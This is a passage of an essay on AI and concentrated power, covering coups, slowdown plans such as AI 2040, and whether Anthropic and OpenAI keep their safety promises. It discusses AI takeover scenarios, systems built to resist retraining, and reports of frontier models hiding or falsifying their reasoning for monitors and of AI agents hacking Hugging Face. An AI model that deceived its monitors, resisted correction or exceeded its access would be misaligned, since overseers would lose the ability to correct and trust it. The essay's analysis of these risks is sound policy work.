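One response is to train AI systems to follow the law even when their owners order otherwise, and to refuse to help anyone seize power. An AI system guarding a parliament would then refuse an illegal order to arrest its members, as a conscientious soldier might. 80,000 Hours also suggests auditing systems for secret loyalties and improving companies' internal security so that insiders can't tamper with training.

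These measures would restore some of the protection that human refusal used to give, but they still depend on who is in charge. A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law, and anyone who controls the training can train the system to comply. Developers could instead build a system that resists retraining, but then nobody could correct any bad values they had given it. It would also have the power over people that Pettit objects to. A more promising approach is to build a system that refuses to help with a coup but lets people shut it down or retrain it, and to require several independent bodies to approve any change. Its safety would then depend on those bodies staying independent.

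### Human rulers and AI rulers

Another response is that even a human dictator would be better than misaligned AI. Tom Davidson questions this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers reward AI systems for being kind and helpful. He thinks today's systems are already nicer than people and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

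But a randomly chosen person wouldn't take over the world, so Davidson compares only the people and AI systems that would. This can reverse the result, because the values of future AI are much harder to predict than people's. For example, people's values might average 50 on a scale where higher is better, with about two-thirds of people within 10 points of that, while AI systems average 60, with about two-thirds within 25 points. If both follow a bell curve and only those who score below 30 would seize power, the people who did so would average about 26 and the AI systems about 18.

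Davidson thinks this picture is too harsh on AI. Developers might give a system fairly good goals but fail to make it accept human control, and it might seize power as a result. People who take over are likely to be unusually self-absorbed, and they may be vengeful or sadistic, which he considers less likely in AI. He leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he worries that developers will increasingly train systems to complete tasks and spend a smaller share of training on kindness.

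His critics in the online discussion stress the risk of extinction. They argue that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that many such goals could lead a powerful system to kill everyone, whereas almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. One commenter answers that a dictator might also kill most people if he could replace them with machines he liked better. Another points out that if anyone survives, their situation could still improve.

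Davidson's evidence is thin because the systems he praises had no realistic chance of ruling anyone, and their polite behavior may be a poor guide to what a system would do with complete power. His comparison also matters more for some decisions than for others. An alignment researcher may have to choose between making AI more obedient and leaving it harder to control, so she needs to know which kind of takeover is worse. A voter considering a ban can object to both, and should compare them with a world in which nobody builds the system.

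### Dangerous weapons and the case for fewer hands

Giving everyone equally capable AI to avoid concentrating power could make mass killing more likely, because advanced AI might help people design weapons that could kill millions. If a million groups had such a system, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it for such an attack, there would be a 63% chance of at least one attack each year. If only ten groups had it, the chance would be about 1%, even if each was 1,000 times as likely to attack.

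Equal power wouldn't necessarily make people free either. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae discusses an imaginary Wild West in which nobody has more power than anyone else. If domination means uncontrolled power over others, it is widespread there. Andreas Schmidt has argued for that conclusion, but MacRae disagrees with him and considers whether domination requires unequal power. On Schmidt's view, someone who opposes domination has a reason to keep the most dangerous AI systems out of most people's hands.

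Supporters of some concentration go further, arguing that a ban on private superweapons needs an enforcer with stronger AI than anyone it polices. Defenses such as vaccines and controls on laboratory materials could reduce the need for such an enforcer, but they would have to work against every cheap weapon that AI could devise. A single developer would also feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. 80,000 Hours grants these points but replies that regulation and international cooperation might manage the same dangers. It also warns that the prospect of sole control could make competition for it more reckless.

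Many people can share control of even a few closely guarded systems. The systems could be accountable to an elected legislature, with independent auditors and courts able to block their use. When a capability is too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing it with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. More government oversight could help officials seize power, so they would need checks too. The danger from weapons may justify restricting access to some systems, but it doesn't justify letting one owner or official control them with nobody able to overrule or remove him.

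## Would slowing AI spread power or concentrate it?

Keeping dangerous systems in few hands reduces some risks and increases others. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a conflict between control and distribution, and slowing AI down can involve the same conflict. Premise 3 of the argument from capture holds that opposition would leave people outside the circle of incumbents better off. Whether a public policy to slow AI would do so depends partly on who enforces it and what else they could do with the power that enforcement requires.

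### Who has to do the stopping

A single developer can slow down without anyone's agreement. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. If it isn't, it can drop out of the race. Carlsmith worries less that dropping out would concentrate power, because it gives nobody new authority. But slowing down alone may not achieve much. A four-month lead gives a developer only four months for safety work, and the companies still racing remain dangerous. If one of four frontier companies dropped out, the other three would control the frontier, although the fourth could still publish safety research for them to use.

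Domestic regulation gives a government the power to stop a project without giving it control of the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Carlsmith imagines a similar body for AI. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the step was safe, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. The companies would continue to compete. Officials could abuse this power, but they already have similar power over many other technologies.

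Rival states would find this much harder to arrange. To show an international body that its next system was safe, the United States might have to reveal how the system worked, and it would expect any Chinese inspectors to send the details home. One solution is for countries to share their secrets and perhaps build AI together in a single project. Another is for one country or coalition to become strong enough to impose restraint on everyone else. Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce a slowdown. But he worries most about restraint that relies on a single project or a dominant state, even a democratic one.

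A longer halt also takes more power to enforce. Governments can track advanced chips because few companies make them and the largest data centers are hard to hide. Research is much harder to track. If the computing needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips. To be confident of a halt lasting decades, they might have to police research worldwide, and he finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary".

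A permanent ban is therefore harder to justify than a three-year pause if the reason is fear of concentrated power.

### The race as a leader and a citizen see it

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more hopeful. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

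Your country has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. If it isn't, each country wants to match what the other does. Leaders who assume that the rival will never cooperate may then cause a race that could have been avoided.

Carlsmith leaves open how good the worlds in which humanity survives would be, and for whom. In this example, which is not his, extinction has a value of 0. A country's leader values survival under his own order at 1, under the rival's at 0.4, and under a mixed order, in which neither country dominates, at 0.7. A citizen who would have no share of power or profit under either country's order values survival under the leader's order at 0.3, under the rival's at 0.2, and under the mixed order at 0.5.

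| What happens | Chance of survival | Expected value for the leader | Expected value for the citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their country builds it first | 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The rival builds it first | 40% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Neither rushes, and power is mixed | 90% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Neither rushes, but one authority dominates | 90% | Depends on who runs it | 0.18 |

If the rival rushes, the leader gains 0.34 by rushing too, but the citizen gains only 0.07. If the rival would hold back, the leader is better off by 0.13 when both hold back than when his country rushes alone, and the citizen is better off by 0.30. A leader who says slowing down would hurt the country may therefore be right about his own interests but wrong about the citizen's.

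They would also disagree about how much danger justifies restraint. If the leader thought rushing carried less than a 37% risk of extinction, he would rush even if the rival held back. The citizen would prefer joint restraint even if rushing were safe, because a mixed order is so much better for her. She should also accept a higher risk that the rival will cheat on an agreement. If cheating would win the rival the race, the leader should sign only if the chance of cheating is below about 28%, while the citizen would gain from an agreement even if that chance were as high as 81%.

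These results change if restraint creates a dominant authority that the citizen can't influence. Suppose this authority lowers the value of the mixed order for her from 0.5 to 0.2, the same as the value of the rival's order. The advantage of joint restraint then shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03, and the remaining 0.03 comes entirely from the lower risk of extinction. If she thought the risk from rushing was below 40%, she would expect to be better off if her own country raced. So for someone who objects to advanced AI only because of capture, premise 3 can be true of one kind of slowdown and false of another.

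### What extra time does to power

A slowdown has to be compared with the alternative, an unrestrained AI race, which also concentrates power. Aguirre expects such a race to move much of social and economic life into systems run by a handful of giant companies, which might take over governments or be taken over by them.

More time could help people prevent power from becoming concentrated. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar says that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and may fail when a government or company has a vast, fast AI workforce. A five-year pause would give American voters at least one presidential election and two congressional ones to demand new checks. If AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, the whole change could happen between elections.

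Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight of a slowdown among several independent bodies, making their work public and giving their powers an expiry date. He adds that even a government that wasn't worried about misaligned AI might join the slowdown to keep a rival from gaining military supremacy.

But extra time helps alignment researchers more reliably than it helps reformers. As Carlsmith notes, technical knowledge is unlikely to get worse during a pause, whereas the distribution of power easily could. For example, a government might spend the pause using existing AI to watch its opponents. It is also harder to tell when a society is ready for superintelligence than when a technical problem has been solved. And a slowdown could shift influence from companies to governments, perhaps especially to their armed forces. Some people would welcome this, but it wouldn't help those who had no say in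 how companies or governments were run.

A slowdown also helps countries that are behind. If democracies lead in AI, they could lose ground to authoritarian states by regulating alone, or by joining an agreement that gave those states time to catch up and access to the democracies' methods. Some advocates of restraint reply that no government could be as bad as extinction, or that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds one first. Carlsmith doubts that either reply justifies ignoring the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

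The citizen in the race example saw little difference between the two countries' orders. People who can vote now and would face prison for dissent under the rival may see an enormous difference. If she valued the rival's order at 0 instead of 0.2, she would gain 0.15 from rushing against a rushing rival, about twice as much as before. She should then be less willing to trust an agreement, though she would still do better under joint restraint if it held.

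### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulation can also strengthen the companies it restricts. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that a licensing process or central agency encourages double standards that help established companies and harm startups. Even a fair agency can have this effect. If a safety case costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a startup with $50 million spends 40%. The startup may give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

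Lawmakers can reduce this problem by choosing different rules. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* prefers limits based on an objective measure, such as the total number of calculations, applied equally to every company. Aguirre combines limits on computing with rules that get stricter as systems become more dangerous. Developers of systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for harm, and would have to pay even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would be protected from this liability. A startup making software for reading X-rays would then face much lighter rules than a frontier company. But a startup trying to challenge the frontier companies directly would lose that protection and have to meet the same expensive requirements.

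A halt to construction can benefit incumbents in another way. If demand for computing keeps rising while nobody can build new data centers, the owners of existing ones can charge more, just as landlords can when a city stops building homes. A moratorium like the one Sanders proposed could limit what AI companies build while making any data centers they already own more valuable. The government could tax the extra profits or auction a limited number of permits, but then the public's gains would depend on the tax or auction as well as on the halt.

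These are good reasons to look closely at who benefits from a particular rule. They don't show that new companies would be better off with no rules. Those companies already have to compete with firms that can spend billions of dollars on chips.

### The cost of waiting

A slowdown could also lead to more deaths, as Bostrom argues. Carlsmith accepts this but thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high. He uses about 0.75%, so for people alive today, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

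The threshold is lower for someone who mainly cares whether humanity has a future. Carlsmith assumes about a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that each year for a few years. But waiting would become more dangerous if AI helped scientists create worse weapons in the meantime.

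Eventually, the harm from another year of delay would outweigh the added safety. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with people who would continue a halt until advanced AI was proved safe. A shorter halt would also require less surveillance, so saving lives and avoiding concentrated power are both reasons to limit its length.

### A plan to slow down and spread power

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for slowing AI and spreading power. It describes how its authors think the next 14 years should go. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the aim as slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

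The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China first track down the world's AI chips. By the plan's estimate, customer records and inspections would find 98.5% of them. The chips go into licensed data centers that both countries can audit, and the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. Private companies keep building and selling AI. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and researchers spend several years using these systems to work on alignment.

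To prevent any company from pulling ahead, the plan makes AI developers publish their research, though not the finished models. Others with enough chips could then build similar models. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports the plan's forecast that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Goldstein and Salib could name only three or four companies at the frontier today.

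Under the plan, the United States also pays its citizens a dividend as AI takes over office work. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These payments depend on the economy growing at double- or even triple-digit rates every year. The plan still projects that AI companies will gain the most from AI, although the slowdown and the loss of their trade secrets would reduce their profits in the short run.

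Under this plan, most other countries would have much less control than the United States and China. Alexander describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote. They would accept the rules in exchange for data centers, access to the systems and a share of future wealth. A farmer in Malawi might gain income and access, but her government could do little if the two powers changed the terms.

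The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

### More power for governments

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan would move power from companies to states instead of spreading it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, quotes his argument that past horrors had more to do with the machinery of the state than with commerce. He worries that governments could abuse the ability to monitor data centers and shut down most AI training. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why politicians would leave superintelligence to private companies at all if they believed it was coming and was this dangerous.

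The authors reply that American presidents already have great power over AI companies. They can use emergency production laws to take control of a company's work, or block its models with export restrictions, and the public may never learn whether they had good reasons. Under the plan, outsiders could check the evidence for a ban. This is a good answer to the worry that officials will act in secret, but a weaker one if officials don't care what the public thinks. A permanent system of inspections and remote shutdowns would also make it easier for such officials to use the powers they already have.

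Alexander thinks critics exaggerate how much surveillance the plan needs. He compares its rules for chips to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people hardly notice. The rules would mainly cover specialized chips, some costing $40,000 each, and not laptops or phones.

That is reassuring about the chips but not about what people do with them. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn points out that if the whole economy runs on AI, a government that can read what passes through the data centers can read almost everything. The plan promises some private use, but 1a3orn says it guarantees full privacy for the equivalent of only 100,000 high-end chips, while allowing up to 100 billion without that guarantee. Someone who helped write the plan replied that it would still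 work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI.

1a3orn also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In one scene, an American president and Xi Jinping argue over a risky training method, threatening and shouting at each other until they agree to ban it. More generally, the result depends on each country's bargaining power. The author who replied invited critics to suggest something better, and argued that even this would improve on the present. He may be right, but people in weaker countries would remain subject to decisions they couldn't contest, which is what Pettit means by domination.

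### Half a plan, or a broken one

Governments might also adopt only the parts of the plan that suit them. Alexander admits that they could adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models without its requirement that companies publish their research. Open-weight models limit what companies can charge and control, so if these models disappeared and nothing replaced them, the slowdown would make capture worse.

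One commenter on 1a3orn's criticism thinks this would happen to any plan short of a complete shutdown, because whoever carried it out would benefit from leaving out the parts that gave power to everyone else. This is a serious problem, but a shutdown doesn't clearly avoid it. Someone would have to enforce a shutdown too, perhaps for decades, and could secretly exempt their own projects.

How a pause on AI is enforced affects how much power each government gets. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this point in comments quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Some ways of pausing AI would let a few governments stop everyone they disliked while exempting themselves. *AI 2040* would put most American data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If either country cheated, the other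 could destroy its data centers but would expect to lose its own in return, so neither could easily use this threat to gain an advantage.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centers in response to cheating. If China caught the United States cheating, for example, destroying the American data centers would mean losing its own, along with much of the new economy that depended on AI. China could instead keep both and start racing, and Davidson fears that it would.

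By then a race could be much more dangerous than it would be now. Davidson calculates that the plan allows the world's computing power to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while holding back improvements in software. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. A runaway improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government or company that cheated might then become too powerful for anyone to stop. The plan would also help China catch up, and Davidson thinks that Chinese dominance would probably lead to a single global dictator.

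He is still sympathetic to the plan because he expects it to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance. He leans toward stopping the growth of computing power first and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less unused capacity for anyone who cheats to exploit, although software improvements are more likely to leak to secret projects.

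The race example gives some idea of how much these doubts should matter to people who are shut out of power. Suppose that if the agreement broke down, the rival would win with a 90% risk of extinction instead of 60%. If the agreement keeps power mixed while it lasts, the citizen should still prefer it to her own country rushing ahead alone, provided its chance of breaking down is below about 70%. If it creates a dominant authority, that limit falls to 19%. She could therefore reasonably accept a 50% chance of breakdown for an agreement that spread power, but not for one that concentrated it.

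## Building safer systems to influence the outcome

Premise 4 of the argument from capture holds that no alternative to opposition would do better for the people left out. Some AI companies present themselves as that alternative. They rely on the safer-builder argument, which for a company has five premises:

- (a) Others will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
- (b) Being at the frontier gives the company influence over safety methods, industry norms and law.
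- (c) That influence does more good than the company does harm by adding speed and competition.
- (d) The company will keep its commitments when they become expensive.
- (e) Its influence extends to who benefits from AI, and not only to how safe the systems are.

A company could meet the first four conditions, make AI much safer, and still become one of the incumbents that the argument from capture is about. Condition (e) therefore matters most to anyone worried about capture.

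### Two companies founded for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a version of this argument. OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015 as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity without needing to earn a financial return. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it kept some of its research private to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. It had also held back the first version of Claude, its main AI model, in 2022.

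Anthropic now takes a different position. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top.

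By September 2026 he no longer thought that was enough. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to the first, because the other two need the agreement of others.

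### Whether others would build it anyway

Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he joined the company. He thinks there is a double-digit chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits don't justify any company developing superintelligence with today's knowledge. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may develop it anyway.

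If one company left, others would very plausibly continue, but it is less clear that they would if a law or treaty bound them all. Each company can truthfully say that its rivals would carry on without it, even if they would all obey a common rule. Carlsmith points out that some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't expect to restrain them by setting an example. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against a rule with penalties.

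Earlier in 2026, Amodei said that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because the recipe for building it is simple and authoritarian countries would keep going. Eight months later, he asked for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that no AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profitably do. If he is right, a safer builder that successfully lobbied for restraint would also remove its main reason for racing.

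### What the influence has achieved

Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which specified the safeguards it would need before developing more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. A California law, SB 53, made this compulsory for large developers in 2025. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had also promoted the idea, and governments were already pressing companies to disclose their safety plans.

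Anthropic has also tried to shape the law directly. Amodei described his part in a long post in December, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). In 2024 he thought California's governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic supported stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Amodei believes the company also played a key role in passing an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

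A campaign group could not have offered the governor a large AI company's neutrality, so this is the kind of influence the safer-builder argument predicts. But the account comes from the person with the most to gain if people believe it. Some readers of the post asked why the head of a private company should design the laws that govern it, and one accused him of seeking control over who may develop AI.

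Amodei has found it easier to win support from other AI companies than in Washington. In September, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had backed his call to slow down. By December, his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

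### The draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from the developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Companies could pay the outside evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

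Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, to Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, lists the main differences. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also override several state AI laws and never allow the Commerce Department to set its own standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

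Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. He thinks its weaknesses came from a company that wanted to protect itself after an erratic executive branch had targeted it.

That fear is reasonable. An official who could block any model at will could punish companies for their politics, and a court would be a useful check. But the fear doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves. The company's draft was weaker on this point than the proposal its chief executive, Amodei, had published four months earlier. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that either a government agency or private organizations "authorized and inspected by the government" should do the testing.

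Anthropic said its draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its author is asking for. Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes, but said he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law.

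The advocates have interests too, since groups that campaign for strict rules gain attention and donors by exposing weak ones. But their objections concern the text of the draft, so anyone can check them. The episode is evidence that helping to shape rules gives a company influence, and that the company may use this influence to protect itself.

### The added speed

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without a certain company. Once rivals copy the company's safety methods, the risk falls by a quarter, to 15%. But the company also adds competition, which makes everyone hurry and raises the risk again. The company makes the world safer overall only if this raises the risk by less than a third, since an increase of a third would bring it back to 20%. Multiplying the 15% risk by 1.2 would bring it to 18%, which is still an improvement, while multiplying it by 1.5 would bring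 it to 22.5%, which is worse than if the company didn't exist.

Nobody has measured either effect. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without the company. He says a fair comparison must also include what all its employees would otherwise be doing. Many of the people most worried about AI safety work there, and some of them might have achieved more in governments, nonprofits or other companies. He also acknowledges that salaries and shares can distort employees' judgment, including his own.

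Anthropic's own progress has become faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data.

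METR measured Anthropic's progress mainly with the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

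METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the project. It has worked with several AI companies before and depends on them for access. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would do the same, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

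The estimate covers one company's research, so it doesn't show how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. But it makes it hard to see Anthropic as a cautious follower that stays close to the frontier only to study it. Another sign that Anthropic is doing more than following is that a mathematician at the company used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

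AI can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, so faster research isn't necessarily more dangerous. Suppose that without AI's help, a dangerous capability is four years away, researchers need three years to learn to control it, and legislators need three years to pass a law on sharing the gains. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the safety methods are ready in one and a half years, before the capability arrives in two, but the law still takes three. A builder that keeps safety and capabilities in balance could therefore still leave the public with less time to decide who benefits.

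A more radical objection is that safety work adds to the danger. Tamlyn Hunt argues in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article from around the end of 2023, that safety research encourages companies to build ever more powerful systems, believing that someone will find the solutions in time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who also believes that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, told Hunt that such work might still raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. With those odds, a safer builder could double humanity's chances and still leave a 98% chance of failure, which would be a good reason for nobody to build. If safety work raised the chance of success from 60% to 90%, it would be extremely valuable.

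### Promises under pressure

An AI developer that plans to be careful later, when the systems are more dangerous, is asking people to trust that it will follow through when it is richer and faces fiercer competition. Anthropic's record on this is mixed.

Some early investors seem to have understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, which it now does. Carlsmith thinks it would be bad if Anthropic had made and broken such a promise. But he notes that it took costly steps to hold back at first, and he distinguishes breaking a promise from benefiting from a real reluctance that it later abandoned. This distinction matters for judging Anthropic's honesty, but it matters less for deciding whether to rely on the company's restraint, since Anthropic stopped holding back in either case.

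The Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped the promise to stop alone while competitors continued. Anthropic reasoned that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones didn't. This reasoning repeats premise (a). A company that builds because others will build anyway can give the same reason for not stopping, however dangerous its systems become.

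Amodei sees some advantage in flexible promises. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that requirements that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the effort of complying with a rigid list, which could still miss some of the biggest risks. Voluntary policies are easier to correct than laws, but they are also easier to weaken, as Carlsmith observed before the February change.

Outside evaluators have also questioned Anthropic's reports about itself. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. In the next such report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's best estimate was just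 below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version hid how unsure Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR publish these criticisms.

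*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be safely released. Both companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

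OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how typical they were or whether some wanted to win an argument with colleagues. However, employees who own shares would probably lose money if their company stopped training models, so those who favor stopping are arguing against their financial interest. The companies' replies come from organizations that need customers, investors and regulators to trust them.

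OpenAI's history is a second test. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". In 2019, it set up a for-profit company to raise money for computing, but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. This was an unusually direct promise about capture. In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the limits. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its board.

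Whether the public lost by this change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually produced $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule and $130 billion under the new one. If it produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the old rule and $2.6 trillion under the new one. The new rule is worse for the nonprofit once the total is above about $1.35 trillion. The old promise was therefore most valuable if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which is the outcome that people worried about capture expect.

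OpenAI's defenders can reply that it could not have raised enough money under the old rules, and that a nonprofit in charge of a failed company would have had nothing to give away. Outsiders also saved part of the original structure. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the change. Investors could still bargain away the limit on profits. A builder's promises are more credible when someone outside the company can enforce them, as public officials could with the nonprofit's control.

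### Becoming the incumbent

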